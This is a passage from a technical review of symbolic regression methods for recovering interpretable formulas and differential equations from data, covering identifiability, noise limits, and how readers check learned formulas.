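Real measurements rarely follow an exact short law. *Interpretable Robotic Friction Learning via Symbolic Regression* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) modelled friction in two joints of an industrial robot arm. The standard hand-built formula has five constants, and a more flexible version has separate constants for each direction of movement. For the first joint, the flexible version had an average error of 0.134 newton-metres, compared with 0.037 for ParFam, 0.041 for PySR and 0.033 for uDSR, each of which took under two minutes. ParFam's formula was about half as long as the flexible hand-built one, and PySR's was shorter still.

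The researchers then let the load on the joint vary. ParFam's error was 1.0 newton-metres and PySR's was 1.3, compared with 3.7 for the simpler hand-built formula, which ignores load. uDSR failed, with an error of 7.2. ParFam was slightly more accurate than PySR, but its formula was almost five times as long.

The study did not compare the formulas with a neural network, so it doesn't show how much accuracy they give up. It is also a weak test of rational functions because the researchers had switched off division, which left ParFam with polynomials inside and around its base functions. They did this because PySR's formulas with division fitted the measurements but had poles between them. The researchers point out that they found the poles easily by reading the formulas, whereas finding such a fault in an opaque model could take extensive testing.

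### Many variables

The number of variables limits all these programs in different ways. ParFam's practical limit of about ten variables rules out 45 of the 122 real datasets in SRBench, and DL-ParFam accepts at most nine. MorphingNet's weighted sums grow only in proportion to the number of inputs. Gao and colleagues tested it with up to 50 inputs, but only a few of them affected the output. The tests therefore show that it can ignore irrelevant variables, but they don't show that it can find a law that depends on 50.

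Images and spectra have hundreds of inputs. Jacobson and colleagues handle them by placing an opaque network, called an encoder, in front of an EQL-style network with weighted sums. The encoder compresses the input to a few numbers, and the symbolic network finds a formula in those numbers. Their first test used simulated materials, each described by 784 pixels, and the aim was to predict the energy stored when the material is stretched. They compared four approaches:

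| Approach | R² on test data |
|---|---|
| PySR on the 784 pixels | 0.434 |
| PySR on an encoder trained only to reproduce the images | 0.107 |
| Encoder and symbolic network trained together | 0.944 |
| PySR on an encoder trained to predict the energy | 0.958 |

PySR's formula for the raw pixels used only four of them. Training the encoder to predict the energy made the difference, and after that it hardly mattered whether a symbolic network or a genetic search found the formula. The jointly trained system gave

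energy ≈ 1.213z₁² + 2.274z₁z₂ + 11.363z₂ + 158.080

This is short, but z₁ and z₂ are outputs of an opaque network. Most of the difficult work takes place before the formula starts.

Their second test predicted the hardness of 784 thin metal films from X-ray patterns. The formula had an R² of 0.73 on test films, compared with 0.50 for the best single feature that specialists normally read from such patterns. One of its two variables increased as the peaks in the pattern became broader. Broader peaks indicate smaller crystals, which are known to make metals harder. Here the researchers could connect an encoder's output to something physical, but only through a separate correlation analysis. They give no score for an opaque network on the same films.

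The symbolic part fit all 31 Feynman equations that Jacobson and colleagues tried with an R² above 0.99, but it recovered only 19 of them. They report that PySR, which uses genetic search, often recovers the exact structure more reliably.

On tabular data, the strongest opaque models are usually boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. There is little evidence on how networks that can be written as formulas compare with them. Continued-fraction networks came within four points of the best opaque model on three tabular datasets, but this was the harder-to-read version. ParFam's good results on SRBench's real data are encouraging, though they cover only datasets with at most ten variables.

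### Extracting a formula from a trained network

PySR's result with the trained encoder illustrates a rival approach, in which researchers train an opaque network first and look for a formula afterwards. The network can have any architecture and be trained with standard methods. The formula search is then easier because the network can generate as many noise-free outputs as the search needs.

Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, argues that copying a network's outputs is different from interpreting the network, because a formula can match the outputs without using the same features. Classifiers are also difficult to interpret because they can distort the feature they use. A network trained to classify points (x, y) as inside or outside a circle may base its decision on x² + y², but its last unit before the final activation could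 compute (x² + y²)³ − 5 or some other distorted version, and the distortion may have no short formula.

Wetzel's solution is to compare gradients instead of outputs. At the point (1, 2), the gradient of x² + y² is (2, 4), and the gradient of (x² + y²)³ − 5 is (150, 300). The second is 75 times longer but points in the same direction. This holds at every point, because an increasing distortion can stretch a gradient but cannot turn it. The method therefore has three steps:

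1. Train the classifier and remove its final activation.
2. Calculate the gradient of the remaining output at many data points, and scale each gradient to length 1.
3. Use genetic programming to find a short formula whose scaled gradients match.

The search can return x² + y² without describing the distortion. The user then has to find the circle's radius separately, because the gradient directions do not contain it. Wetzel proves that two smooth functions with the same gradient directions carry the same information, provided the data fill a connected region without gaps. Image and categorical data often violate this condition, and activations with corners, such as ReLU, cause numerical errors in the gradients.

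Extracting a formula from a trained network still requires a formula search at the end, with its own list of functions, and that search can fail or return a formula that is only roughly right. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, the KAN's median error roughly tripled, from 0.0049 to 0.015, when named functions replaced its splines. A network that is a formula from the start avoids this loss. But for inputs such as images, where the useful variables are unknown, some opaque stage seems unavoidable at present, and the practical choice is whether to train the formula together with that stage or afterwards.

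### Formula search with language models

A newer competing approach uses a language model to propose formulas. In LLM-SR, the model writes each candidate as a short Python program and receives the best earlier attempts as input before it proposes more. Jacobson and colleagues see the main promise of this approach in its connection to scientific literature, since a language model can start from published hypotheses. ParFam and MorphingNet use only a problem's numerical data.

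The same knowledge makes the usual benchmarks unreliable. Feynman's equations appear in many textbooks, so a language model that returns one may have recalled it from the variable names. Jacobson and colleagues note that systems of language-model agents already recover benchmark equations accurately, but consider it an open question whether this will carry over to real research problems.

The language model is also only part of the system. Wang and colleagues found that LLM-SR often discarded good structures because a standard optimiser had fitted their constants badly.

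Neither Scholl and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues compare their networks with a language-model search. Such a comparison would need laws that do not appear in the literature, the same data and time limit for every program, and a current language model, because these models have improved greatly since LLM-SR appeared.

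## When data determine the formula

Suppose a formula f fits measurements at the inputs x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Then for every value of c,

f(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂) … (x − xₙ)

fits them equally well, because the added product is zero at all of those inputs. If the law is y = 2x and the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, the formula 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) passes through all three points and predicts 8 + 6c at x = 4, which can be any number. A fourth measurement would fix c, but someone could then add a product with four factors. Anyone who claims to have recovered a law from data has therefore restricted the class of formulas, preferred simple ones, or done both.

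Restricting the form of a formula is sometimes enough for data to determine it. Two ratios of polynomials, with numerators and denominators of degree at most d, must be the same function if they agree at 2d + 1 points. This is because the numerator of their difference has degree at most 2d, so it cannot have 2d + 1 zeros unless it is zero everywhere. Three exact measurements are therefore enough to distinguish Langmuir's law from every other ratio of degree at most one. Adding base functions can remove this guarantee. For example, sin x and sin((1 + 2π)x) agree at every whole number, so even infinitely many measurements at whole numbers cannot distinguish them.

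### What one solution reveals

When the law describes how something evolves, a researcher can't choose the law's inputs freely. Let u be a quantity that depends on time t and position x, such as the temperature along a rod. Suppose the law is uₜ = F(u, uₓ), where uₜ is the rate of change of u in time and uₓ is its slope in space. The data contain only the pairs (u, uₓ) that the system produces.

Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, prove that F is the only law in its class exactly when no other function in the class, apart from zero itself, vanishes on all of those pairs. If such a function H exists, F + H fits too, so H does the same job as the product above. Take u = sin(x + t), which satisfies uₜ = uₓ. Its slope is cos(x + t), so u² + uₓ² is always 1, and the same data satisfy

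uₜ = uₓ + u² + uₓ² − 1

The law is unique among linear laws but not among polynomials. The condition for uniqueness becomes stricter as the class grows:

| Class of laws | The data single out one law if |
|---|---|
| Linear | no input is a weighted sum of the others |
| Polynomial | no polynomial equation connects the inputs |
| Analytic, which includes sines and exponentials | the observed combinations of inputs fill some area or volume (sufficient, but not always necessary) |
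| Any continuous law | the observed combinations come arbitrarily close to every possible one |

A symbolic network with sines, exponentials and denominators that are never zero contains only analytic functions, so the third row is the relevant one. The function u = (x + 2t)eᵗ passes this test, and uₜ = u + 2uₓ is the only analytic law in u and uₓ that it satisfies. At any fixed time, however, u is linear in x, so its second derivative uₓₓ is zero. If the researcher includes uₓₓ as an extra input to be safe, uₜ = u + 2uₓ + uₓₓ fits equally well, and the law can no longer be identified from the data.

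Choosing the shortest formula that fits the data does not always recover the true law. The Korteweg–De Vries equation for waves in shallow water, uₜ = −6uuₓ − uₓₓₓ, has a solution in which a single hump travels at a constant speed c without changing shape. Any such wave also satisfies the shorter equation uₜ = −cuₓ, so a program that chooses the shortest formula will return the wrong equation if its data come from one hump. Data from two humps of different heights would rule out the shorter equation, because taller humps travel faster.

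### Which states the data visit

Consider a mass on a spring with position x and velocity v, where x changes at the rate v and v changes at the rate −x. If the starting energy is such that x² + v² = 1, it keeps that value forever, and the law

rate of change of v = −x(x² + v²)

fits the recording perfectly. It describes a different spring, which becomes stiffer when it swings further. Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025), in *When is a System Discoverable from Data?*, prove that a conserved quantity of this kind always prevents a trajectory from determining the law among all analytic ones. Recording more orbits doesn't remove the difficulty, because one can multiply together a factor for each orbit, as with the data points at the start. It does make the rival laws more complicated, which helps if the class has a limit on degree.

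A chaotic trajectory passes through many more states. Shumaylov and colleagues prove that one trajectory of the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables, determines its law among analytic laws. The paper's subtitle, "Discovery Requires Chaos", is stronger than its results for analytic laws, because one of its examples, a damped oscillation that spirals to rest, determines its law without chaos.

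Chaos matters even less when the list of candidate terms is short. In *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026) changed one constant in a model of the atmosphere so that it settled to rest, repeated a cycle or became chaotic, while its equations kept the same form. They ran PySR and SINDy, a program that fits a weighted sum of listed terms and drops those with small weights, and scored the results from 0 to 1 for correct terms and accurate coefficients. Data from the system at rest never scored above 0.25, even with 10,000 points. Scores for a small cycle levelled off at about 0.64 with SINDy and 0.89 with PySR. Scores for a larger cycle and all the chaotic cases reached at least 0.99 by about 2,100 points. When the list contained only the true terms, both programs also recovered the law perfectly from the small cycle, but they still failed with the system at rest.

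In another test, the list left out every true term, so every term in SINDy's equation was wrong. On two of the five small-cycle recordings, the equation still predicted unseen data with an R² of 1.00.

Gallo and colleagues also give a measure of how hard it is to tell two laws apart. Let D be the average squared difference between their predicted rates over the states the system visits. The number of measurements needed is proportional to the variance of the errors in the estimated rates, divided by D. More data or less noise will help if D is small, but if D is zero, as for the two springs on one orbit, only new states or prior knowledge will help.

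### A theorem for perfect data

Morina and colleagues prove what a symbolic network recovers as measurements become complete. They treat both the state u and the law f as unknown, and choose them together by minimising

λ‖uₜ − f(u, uₓ)‖² + μ‖Ku − y‖² + R

The first term measures how badly the state obeys the law. In the second, y stands for the measurements and K for the measuring process, so this term compares what the instruments would have recorded from the state u with what they did record. R penalises the size of the state and of the network's coefficients, usually with an L1 penalty on the coefficients. The numbers λ and μ set the weight of each misfit. (The theorem also allows powers other than squares.)

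The theorem needs four main assumptions:

1. The chosen network can express the true law exactly.
2. Every denominator stays above a fixed positive number for all real inputs.
3. The measurements become complete, which means that in the limit they determine the state, and the noise disappears. Meanwhile λ and μ grow without limit, but μ grows slowly enough that μ times the noise still goes to zero.
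4. Training finds the global minimum for each set of measurements.

The state must also be smooth enough for the derivatives in the law to behave well.

The argument compares the best candidate with the true state and law, which are also among the candidates. Because the network can express the true law, the first misfit of the true pair is exactly zero, so its objective value is little more than its penalty once μ times the noise is small. The best candidate's objective value can be no larger. As λ and μ grow, the best candidate's misfits must therefore shrink to zero, while its penalty, and with it the size of its coefficients, stays bounded, so a subsequence of the coefficients converges. The positive bound on the denominators ensures that the limit is still a valid network, and its law fits the true state exactly. The same comparison with any other law that fits the true state shows that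 none has a smaller penalty than this limit.

The theorem guarantees a law that fits the complete data with the smallest possible penalty. If only one law that the network can express fits these data, it must be the true one, and the learned laws converge to it on every bounded range of inputs. The theorem assumes this uniqueness, called identifiability, and the results of Scholl and colleagues can sometimes establish it.

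The fourth assumption is the hardest to satisfy in practice, because one usually cannot check whether a minimum is global. Morina and colleagues also leave open how fast the laws converge, so the theorem cannot be used to work out how many measurements are enough. *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data* (2026) starts to address that question for ordinary differential equations, which have no spatial variable, by analysing how much data from several solutions is needed.

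In an earlier paper, *On uniqueness in structured model learning*, Morina and Holler (2024) penalise the law as a function, through its overall size and its steepest slope, instead of penalising only its coefficients. Even if many laws fit complete data, exactly one of them minimises this penalty. When the rest of the model is known, that law agrees with the truth at the visited states. At other states, it depends on the choice of penalty, so it may differ from the truth.

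### Two linear tests

Morina and colleagues first tested the theorem on the function (x + 2t)eᵗ, whose law is uₜ = u + 2uₓ. They imitated increasingly complete measurements by keeping the lowest 50% of the frequencies in the data, then gradually more, up to all of them. The errors fell as the theorem predicts. With the most complete data, the network learned

uₜ = 1.006u − 0.005uₓ² + 2.116uₓ − 0.535

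The formula contains both correct terms, with coefficients within 6% of the true ones, but it also contains a square and a constant of −0.535 that don't belong. In these data, uₓ runs from 1 to about 20. Over that range, the square, the constant and the excess 0.116uₓ nearly cancel, and their sum stays between about −0.42 and 0.14, while uₜ reaches 241. At uₓ = 100, their sum would be −39. The fit is good, and the theorem guarantees the exact law only in the limit, but a reader who took this formula literally would look for a physical source of the constant.

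Their other test used u = exp(x − t). This function equals its own slope, so it satisfies

uₜ = a₁u + a₂uₓ

for any two coefficients that add up to −1. The theorem guarantees a law with the smallest penalty, but here that does not settle the matter. If neither coefficient is positive, the sum of their absolute values is −(a₁ + a₂), which is always 1. The laws −u, −uₓ and −0.5u − 0.5uₓ all have the same L1 norm. Only pairs with a positive coefficient, such as 1 and −2, cost more.

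Under uₜ = −u, the quantity decays in place, while under uₜ = −uₓ, it moves to the right without decaying. From a uniform starting state, the first law predicts a decline and the second predicts no change. The network learned −0.982u − 0.016uₓ. Morina and colleagues take this as support for the theorem. The result is consistent with the theorem, but the penalty cannot explain why nearly all the weight went to u. Something else must have favoured u, perhaps the optimiser or small errors in the computed slopes. A penalty on the squares of the coefficients would give a unique answer, −0.5u − 0.5uₓ, but there would be no more reason to think it true.

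These tests also had hardly any noise. According to the stated formula, the program raised a random number between 0.5 and 1.5 to the power 0.1M/m³, where M is 100 and m runs from 50 to 100, and multiplied each measurement by the result. The power is at most 0.00008, so the noise changed the data by less than 0.006%, falling to 0.0007% for the most complete measurements. The later experiments used the same formula. The weight μ, which goes to infinity in the theorem, only rose from 0.5 to 1.

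### Seven small systems

The next tests used seven systems of two equations each, the same kind of problem as the 14 equations for changing systems in SRBench. Morina and colleagues trained on 10 to 80 trajectories per system and repeated each experiment with 15 random seeds. These are some of the best formulas from the most complete data:

| Equation | True law | Best formula found | Largest error |
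|---|---|---|---|
| Lotka–Volterra, x | −x² − 2xy + 3x | −0.97x² − 1.97xy + 2.91x | 0.14 |
| Glider, x | −0.05x² − sin y | −0.05x² − 0.999 sin y | 0.01 |
| Bar magnets, x | −sin x + 0.5 sin(x − y) | −0.994 sin x − 0.495 sin(−0.98x + 1.02y) | 0.05 |
| Bacterial respiration, y | (5x² − xy + 10)/(0.5x² + 1) | (3.52x² + 1.36xy − 0.40y² + …)/(0.35x² + 0.21xy − 0.16y + 0.90) | 0.13 |

The formulas have the right terms for both equations of the Lotka–Volterra, van der Pol, glider and bar-magnet systems. Those for the y-equations of the glider and the magnets are printed with a reversed sign, which must be a misprint because the stated errors are only 0.15 and 0.10. Bacterial respiration and shear flow, which contain ratios or products of trigonometric functions, were much harder. The formula in the last row is about as accurate as the one for Lotka–Volterra, but its denominator contains terms in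 xy and y that the law does not have. The predator–prey results were mixed.

The researchers made the task easier by designing each network to match the known formula. The network for Lotka–Volterra used polynomials of degree two, and the one for the magnets used sines and cosines. The glider network used a sine for the x-equation, and a cosine and a denominator for the y-equation. This is a reasonable way to test a theorem that assumes the network can express the law, but it is weak evidence that the method can discover an unknown law.

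The choice of seed is another advantage. The table gives the best of 15 runs and its distance from the true law. A researcher who doesn't know the law can't calculate that distance, so they would have to choose a run by its fit to the data and might choose a different one.

The theorem also does not cover several of the tests, because the laws for the glider, predator–prey and shear flow have denominators that can be zero, such as x, x + 1 and sin y. A smooth system with only two variables and fixed rules cannot be chaotic, though Morina and colleagues describe the seven systems that way. Chaos would help with identifiability, but the many different starting points probably helped instead.

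### Patterns in two dimensions

The Brusselator is a model of two reacting chemicals, u and v, that spread through a surface and can form spots or stripes:

uₜ = DᵤΔu + a − (b + 1)u + u²v

vₜ = DᵥΔv + bu − u²v

Here Δu measures how far u lies below its average immediately around it, and Dᵤ and Dᵥ set how fast the chemicals spread. Morina and colleagues simulated three versions with increasingly sharp patterns and found recovery difficult in all three, especially for v.

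They compared three networks on the hardest version. The degree-two polynomial cannot contain u²v, and its error stayed high however complete the data were. The degree-three polynomial gave the best results. The largest network also had sines and a denominator. It can express everything the cubic can, but it succeeded only when the data kept at least 88% of the frequencies, and then with fewer of the seeds. The theorem applies to both of the larger networks, since both contain the law, so the difference in their results comes from its assumption that training finds the global minimum.

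Prior knowledge made the problem easier. When the researchers constrained the network so that Δu and Δv could appear only as separate terms, never multiplied by u or v, it recovered both spreading rates accurately in the easy and medium versions, given nearly complete data. In the hard version it still failed to recover Dᵥ. This is an example of what Morina and Holler call structured model learning, in which researchers keep the physics they trust and learn only the rest.

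The last system is a model of transport through a membrane:

uₜ = 0.1Δu + v/(1 + u) − 0.5u

vₜ = 0.2Δv + e⁻¹ − e⁻ᵘv

The network for v had an exponential available and found the right structure in almost every run. A typical result was 0.198Δv − 0.975ve^(−0.968u) + 0.370, where the true constant is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368. The network for u found v/(1 + u) only in the best runs, and other seeds stopped at local minima. Even the best runs had a largest error of about 4, although v/(1 + u) is only 0.5 at the system's equilibrium. A user-supplied exponential therefore seems easier to learn than a ratio that training has to build from its coefficients. Morina and colleagues present these experiments as a first demonstration and say that performance remains limited.

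### How much noise a law can survive

With realistic noise, the true formula may no longer be the most plausible explanation of the data. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, ask when this happens. They score each formula by its description length, the amount of information needed to write down the formula and then use it to write down the data. A complicated formula takes more information to write down but leaves smaller errors to record. When noise makes up most of the data, the smaller errors no longer make up for the longer formula, and a simpler formula has the shorter description length.

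In the extreme case, the winner is a constant. Setting the two description lengths equal gives the noise level s at which this happens on average:

s² = V / (e^((2Δ + (k − 1) ln N)/N) − 1)

In this formula, V is the variance of the law's values over the inputs, N is the number of data points and k is the number of constants in the law. Δ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much less plausible the law is than a constant before anyone sees the data. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues based this plausibility on how often each operation appears in a collection of real equations.

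Suppose the law has three constants, V is 1 and Δ is 10. With 100 data points, s is about 1.7, so the noise could be larger than the variation it hides. With 1,000 points, s is about 5.4. These values are upper bounds, because a formula of intermediate length may be preferred to the true one at a lower noise level. For one law with 100 points, other formulas began to be preferred at a noise level of about 0.6, and above 2 they were preferred on virtually every dataset. Beyond that point, no method can identify the true law from the data unless it starts from different assumptions about which formulas are plausible. The limit rises with the amount of data, so enough measurements can overcome any finite noise if the inputs vary enough to distinguish the candidate formulas.

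A formula can predict well even when the law has passed this limit. At very high noise, the wrong formula predicted new data almost as well as the noise allowed. Predictions were worst in the transition, where the true law was selected on only some datasets.

Laws of change are harder to learn from noisy data, because most programs need rates that nobody has measured. If each reading has an error of 0.01 and the readings are 0.01 seconds apart, the usual estimate of the rate from the two neighbouring readings has an error of about 0.7. Cabanas-Tirapu, Cobo-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Integral Bayesian symbolic regression for optimal discovery of governing equations*, avoid estimating rates by solving each candidate equation forward in time and comparing the result with the readings. In tests on logistic growth and a predator-prey system, the true law became unlearnable at low noise when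 rates were estimated, but their method could still recover it at much higher noise. Smoothing the readings helped when noise was high but did harm when it was low, because smoothed data look more reliable than they are. The joint fit in the theorem has a similar advantage in principle, because it can correct the state and the law together.

Noise also makes it harder to tell whether a law is unique. For linear laws, Scholl and colleagues put the values of u and uₓ in the columns of a table and calculate its smallest singular value, which is zero if one column is a multiple of the other. For exp(x − 3t), the columns are identical, but even without noise, small errors in the computed slopes gave a value of 10. They got the right answer by computing the slopes with increasingly accurate methods and watching the value fall towards zero.

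*Robust identifiability for symbolic recovery of differential equations* (Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok, 2024) added thresholds that account for noise, so that the tests give one of three answers: unique, not unique, or undecided. The test for linear laws correctly recognised unique laws until the noise level reached 0.1, but recognised non-unique ones only up to about 10⁻⁵. For more general laws, the limits were 10⁻⁶ for unique laws and 10⁻⁹ for non-unique ones. Non-unique laws are harder to recognise because noise makes dependent columns look independent. With ordinary measurements, a researcher can therefore sometimes confirm that a linear law is unique, but can rarely show that it is not.

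## How people read and check a learned formula

### One formula, term by term

One of the systems on which Morina and colleagues tested ParFam is a model of predators and prey. For the growth rate of the predators, the best of 15 runs returned

(−0.70xy + 0.05xy² + 0.05y²) / (−0.71x − 0.70)

where x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, in suitable units. The law behind the data is

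y(x/(x + 1) − 0.075y)

The two look unrelated because ParFam puts everything over one denominator and scales that denominator's coefficients. Dividing top and bottom by −0.71 undoes the scaling:

(0.986xy − 0.070xy² − 0.070y²) / (x + 0.986)

Over a common denominator, the true law is (xy − 0.075xy² − 0.075y²)/(x + 1), so every learned term has a partner and none is left over. The last two terms of the learned numerator add up to −0.070y²(x + 1), and the factor x + 1 almost cancels the denominator. The formula is therefore very nearly

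y(0.986x/(x + 0.986) − 0.070y)

An ecologist can read this version. The first part is the growth each predator gets from eating, which rises with the number of prey but levels off at 0.986 because a predator can eat only a limited amount. It has the same shape as Langmuir's law and reaches half its maximum at x = 0.986. The second part reduces each predator's growth as more predators compete with each other. For a fixed number of prey, the two parts balance at y = 14x/(x + 1), so even unlimited prey can support no more than 14 units of predators. Under the true law, the limit is 13.3.

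The learned denominator is zero at x = −0.70/0.71, or about −0.99, close to the true pole at −1. The theorem of Morina and colleagues requires positive denominators, so it gives no guarantee for this formula. Reversing all the signs in the fraction makes the denominator positive for positive x, but it doesn't remove the pole. The pole is harmless here because x, the number of prey, is never negative, and for x ≥ 0 the absolute value of the denominator is at least 0.70.

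The learned equation for the prey is less accurate, with a largest error of 0.40 compared with 0.03 for the predators, and it is so long that Morina and colleagues print only part of it. An ecologist would expect the same ratio in both equations, since the prey that disappear are the ones the predators eat. The true laws do share the term xy/(x + 1). The printed part of the learned denominator for the prey is −0.48x − 0.88, which is zero at −1.83 instead of −0.99. The unprinted terms may change this, but the mismatch is a good reason to distrust the equation, and someone could notice it without knowing the true law.

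### Does the printed formula match the network?

The simplest check is to run the exported formula and the trained network on the same inputs. Gao and colleagues do this for every candidate that MorphingNet exports. The check matters because people usually tidy a formula before they print it. Morina and colleagues set all coefficients smaller than 0.015 to zero and rounded most of the others to two decimals. At x = 0.74 and y = 5.67, where neither population changes under the true laws, the printed formula gives the predators a growth rate of 0.11, well above the stated largest error. Rounding probably explains this, since the rate would be almost exactly zero if the two coefficients printed as 0.05 were 0.0525 before rounding.

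At the same point, terms with small coefficients have a large effect. The term with coefficient 0.70 adds 2.40 to the growth rate, and the two terms with coefficient 0.05 together subtract 2.28. Removing all terms with coefficients below 0.06 would have deleted the competition between predators. Jacobson and colleagues therefore report how much each term of a candidate equation contributes to its predictions, along with the equation's sensitivity to each input and its uncertainty.

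Running the printed formula would also settle a puzzle from a 2022 competition that the organisers of SRBench held, which de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science*, describe. In one task, only the odd-numbered variables out of 20 mattered. The best-ranked formula, from PySR, was

7.1x₁ + x₂x₃ + 0.27x₆²x₇

and de Franca and colleagues conclude that it uses two irrelevant variables. But the true law contains the terms 0.91x₃x₅ and 0.26x₁₁²x₁₃, and these four variables are the second, third, sixth and seventh of the odd-numbered ones. The formula may well be partly right, with its variables renumbered somewhere along the way.

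This check catches errors from rounding, deleted terms and copying, but not a network that has learned the wrong thing, because the formula will still match the network.

The next step is to simplify the formula, usually with an algebra program that collects terms and cancels common factors. This often reveals a familiar law, but slightly wrong constants can prevent it. In another task of the competition, the true denominator was 0.2(x₁² + x₂²) + 1. Operon returned a product that included two square roots, identical except that one contained 0.19 and the other 0.21. If both contained 0.2, the roots would combine to give the true denominator, but an algebra program would not change the constants. *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) calls tests for an exact symbolic match brittle and relies mainly on prediction errors inside and outside the training range. Simplifying can also hide a pole. For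 example, x(x − 2)/(x − 2) becomes x, which is defined at x = 2, although the original formula is not.

### Signs, limits and units

A reader can then check the formula in extreme cases. With no predators, every term in the numerator is zero, so the predator population stays at zero. With no prey, the growth rate is −0.071y² and the predators decline. With abundant prey, growth per predator approaches a limit, which is lower when there are more predators. The units are also consistent if 0.986 is a number of prey.

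Such tests catch wrong signs and missing effects, but not a coefficient of 0.070 in place of 0.075. They can also make a correct feature look wrong. Without prey, the death rate per predator is 0.071y, which shrinks as the predators die out, so the last survivors starve more and more slowly. An ecologist might reject the formula for this reason, but the true law behaves the same way.

### Proving that a denominator is never zero

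The predator formula has a denominator simple enough to check at a glance. Longer denominators need a proof that they are never zero, because a pole can lie between the inputs someone tests. For example, x² − 3x + 2.24 is positive at every whole number from 0 to 5 but is zero at 1.4 and 1.6.

Sturm's theorem, which Morina and colleagues mention as a test for positive denominators in one variable, counts the zeros exactly. Start with the polynomial and its derivative, here 2x − 3. Divide the first by the second and reverse the sign of the remainder, which gives 0.01. (For higher degrees, continue dividing each result into the one before it until the remainder is a constant.) Then evaluate the whole sequence at both ends of the range and count how often the sign changes:

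| x | x² − 3x + 2.24 | 2x − 3 | 0.01 | Sign changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | −3 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 5 | 12.24 | 7 | 0.01 | 0 |

The difference, two, is the number of zeros in between. They are at 1.4 and 1.6.

With several variables, one option is interval arithmetic, which calculates with whole ranges instead of single numbers. For x² − xy + y² + 0.1, with x and y between −1 and 1, the squares lie between 0 and 1 and the product between −1 and 1, so the sum lies between −0.9 and 3.1. This range includes zero, so it doesn't show whether the sum is always positive. It is too wide because the calculation doesn't account for the same x appearing in both x² and xy. Cutting the region into 100 squares with sides of 0.2 and repeating the calculation in each proves that the sum is always positive. But the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of variables.

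The other option is to rewrite the polynomial as a sum of squares:

(x − y/2)² + 0.75y² + 0.1

This can never fall below 0.1, whatever the range. Programs can search for such a form, but some positive polynomials do not have one, so a failed search does not prove a pole exists.

A proof of this kind covers every input in the chosen range, but it doesn't show that the formula is correct or even well behaved. A denominator proven to be positive could still be as small as 0.0001, which can make the output very large. Researchers can also impose constraints during the search for a formula. *Auditable unit-aware thresholds in symbolic regression via logistic-gated operators* describes work on genetic programming that uses counterexamples to build in formal constraints.

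### Outside the data and across runs

The best way to tell a law from a close imitation is usually to test the formula on data from outside the training range. In the 2022 competition, one task used the function erf(0.22x) + 0.17 sin(5.5x), an S-shaped curve with a small ripple. The programs trained on x from −15 to 15 and had to predict the function for x up to 40. Most did badly, often with a negative R². They typically approximated the S-curve and missed the sine. This test requires data from outside the training range, and a formula that works up to 40 may still fail at 100.

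Researchers can also repeat the training with different random seeds and compare the formulas. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026), on collisions between heavy atomic nuclei, took its equations from 25 separate runs of PySR. Among formulas that were similarly accurate, simple and well behaved, it preferred those that came up in more of the runs. Getting the same formula repeatedly suggests that it did not depend on a particular seed. But all runs share the same data and base functions, so they can all produce the same wrong formula if the data fit more than one law or the right base function is missing.

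### What counts as understanding

All these checks assume that the reader understands the formula. As Marcinkevičs and Vogt explain, Lipton separates the question of how a model works from the question of what else we can learn from it. An interpretable model lets us answer the first question, while an explanation added afterwards helps only with the second. One of Lipton's tests is whether a reader can step through the whole calculation. A second is decomposability, which means that each input, constant and intermediate result has an intuitive meaning. The predator formula passes both tests. The formula that Jacobson and colleagues found for the energy of a stretched material passes only the first, because anyone can do the arithmetic but its variables are the outputs of an opaque network.

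Rudin goes further, arguing that for high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an opaque model with an explanation attached if a readable model predicts equally well. Rudin thinks such a readable model often exists, because many datasets show no real trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Lipton's doubts make this rule harder to apply. If no type of model is readable by nature, someone has to show that a particular formula is readable before it can replace an opaque model.

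Marcinkevičs and Vogt describe Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim's three ways to evaluate how interpretable a model is. The easiest is to calculate a formal measure, such as the length of a formula. A better way is to give people a simplified task and see how they do. The strongest evidence comes from experts who use the model for its real purpose, such as doctors making diagnoses. Research on symbolic regression relies almost entirely on formal measures.

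### Can readers predict what a formula will do?

An exception is a survey by Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*. They generated 1,000 random formulas and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. Some questions asked for the output at given inputs, such as the value of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28, which is about −41. Others asked how a formula behaves over a range, such as whether it is always defined. Each of the 334 respondents answered eight questions and rated their confidence in each answer.

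The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence and fitted the result, as a percentage, with a formula of its own:

79.1 − 0.2s − 0.5o − 3.4f − 4.5c

Here s is the number of symbols, o the number of operations, f the number of operations beyond ordinary arithmetic, such as sines and roots, and c the number of times one of these is applied directly to another. Nesting these operations therefore hurts most, and an extra symbol hardly matters. This gives some support to ParFam's single hidden layer, which rules out such nesting.

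By this measure, the predator formula scores 68 as ParFam printed it, with 25 symbols, and 74 after being rewritten with 13. But cos(√x), with three symbols, scores 66, slightly below the 25-symbol version. Most people would probably disagree with that ranking. The model explained only about half the variation in the answers, and its average error was 26%, far larger than the differences between these scores. The respondents came from universities, Twitter and a Reddit forum for people who enjoy mathematics, so the results may not apply to doctors or engineers.

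Virgolin and colleagues then used the score in place of formula length in a genetic search. On 13 datasets, the resulting formulas were at least as accurate as those found using length, for the same balance between accuracy and readability. The team judged the new formulas to be more interpretable but did not test them on a second group of people. *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (2021) collects feedback from the user during the search and learns a separate estimate of readability for each person.

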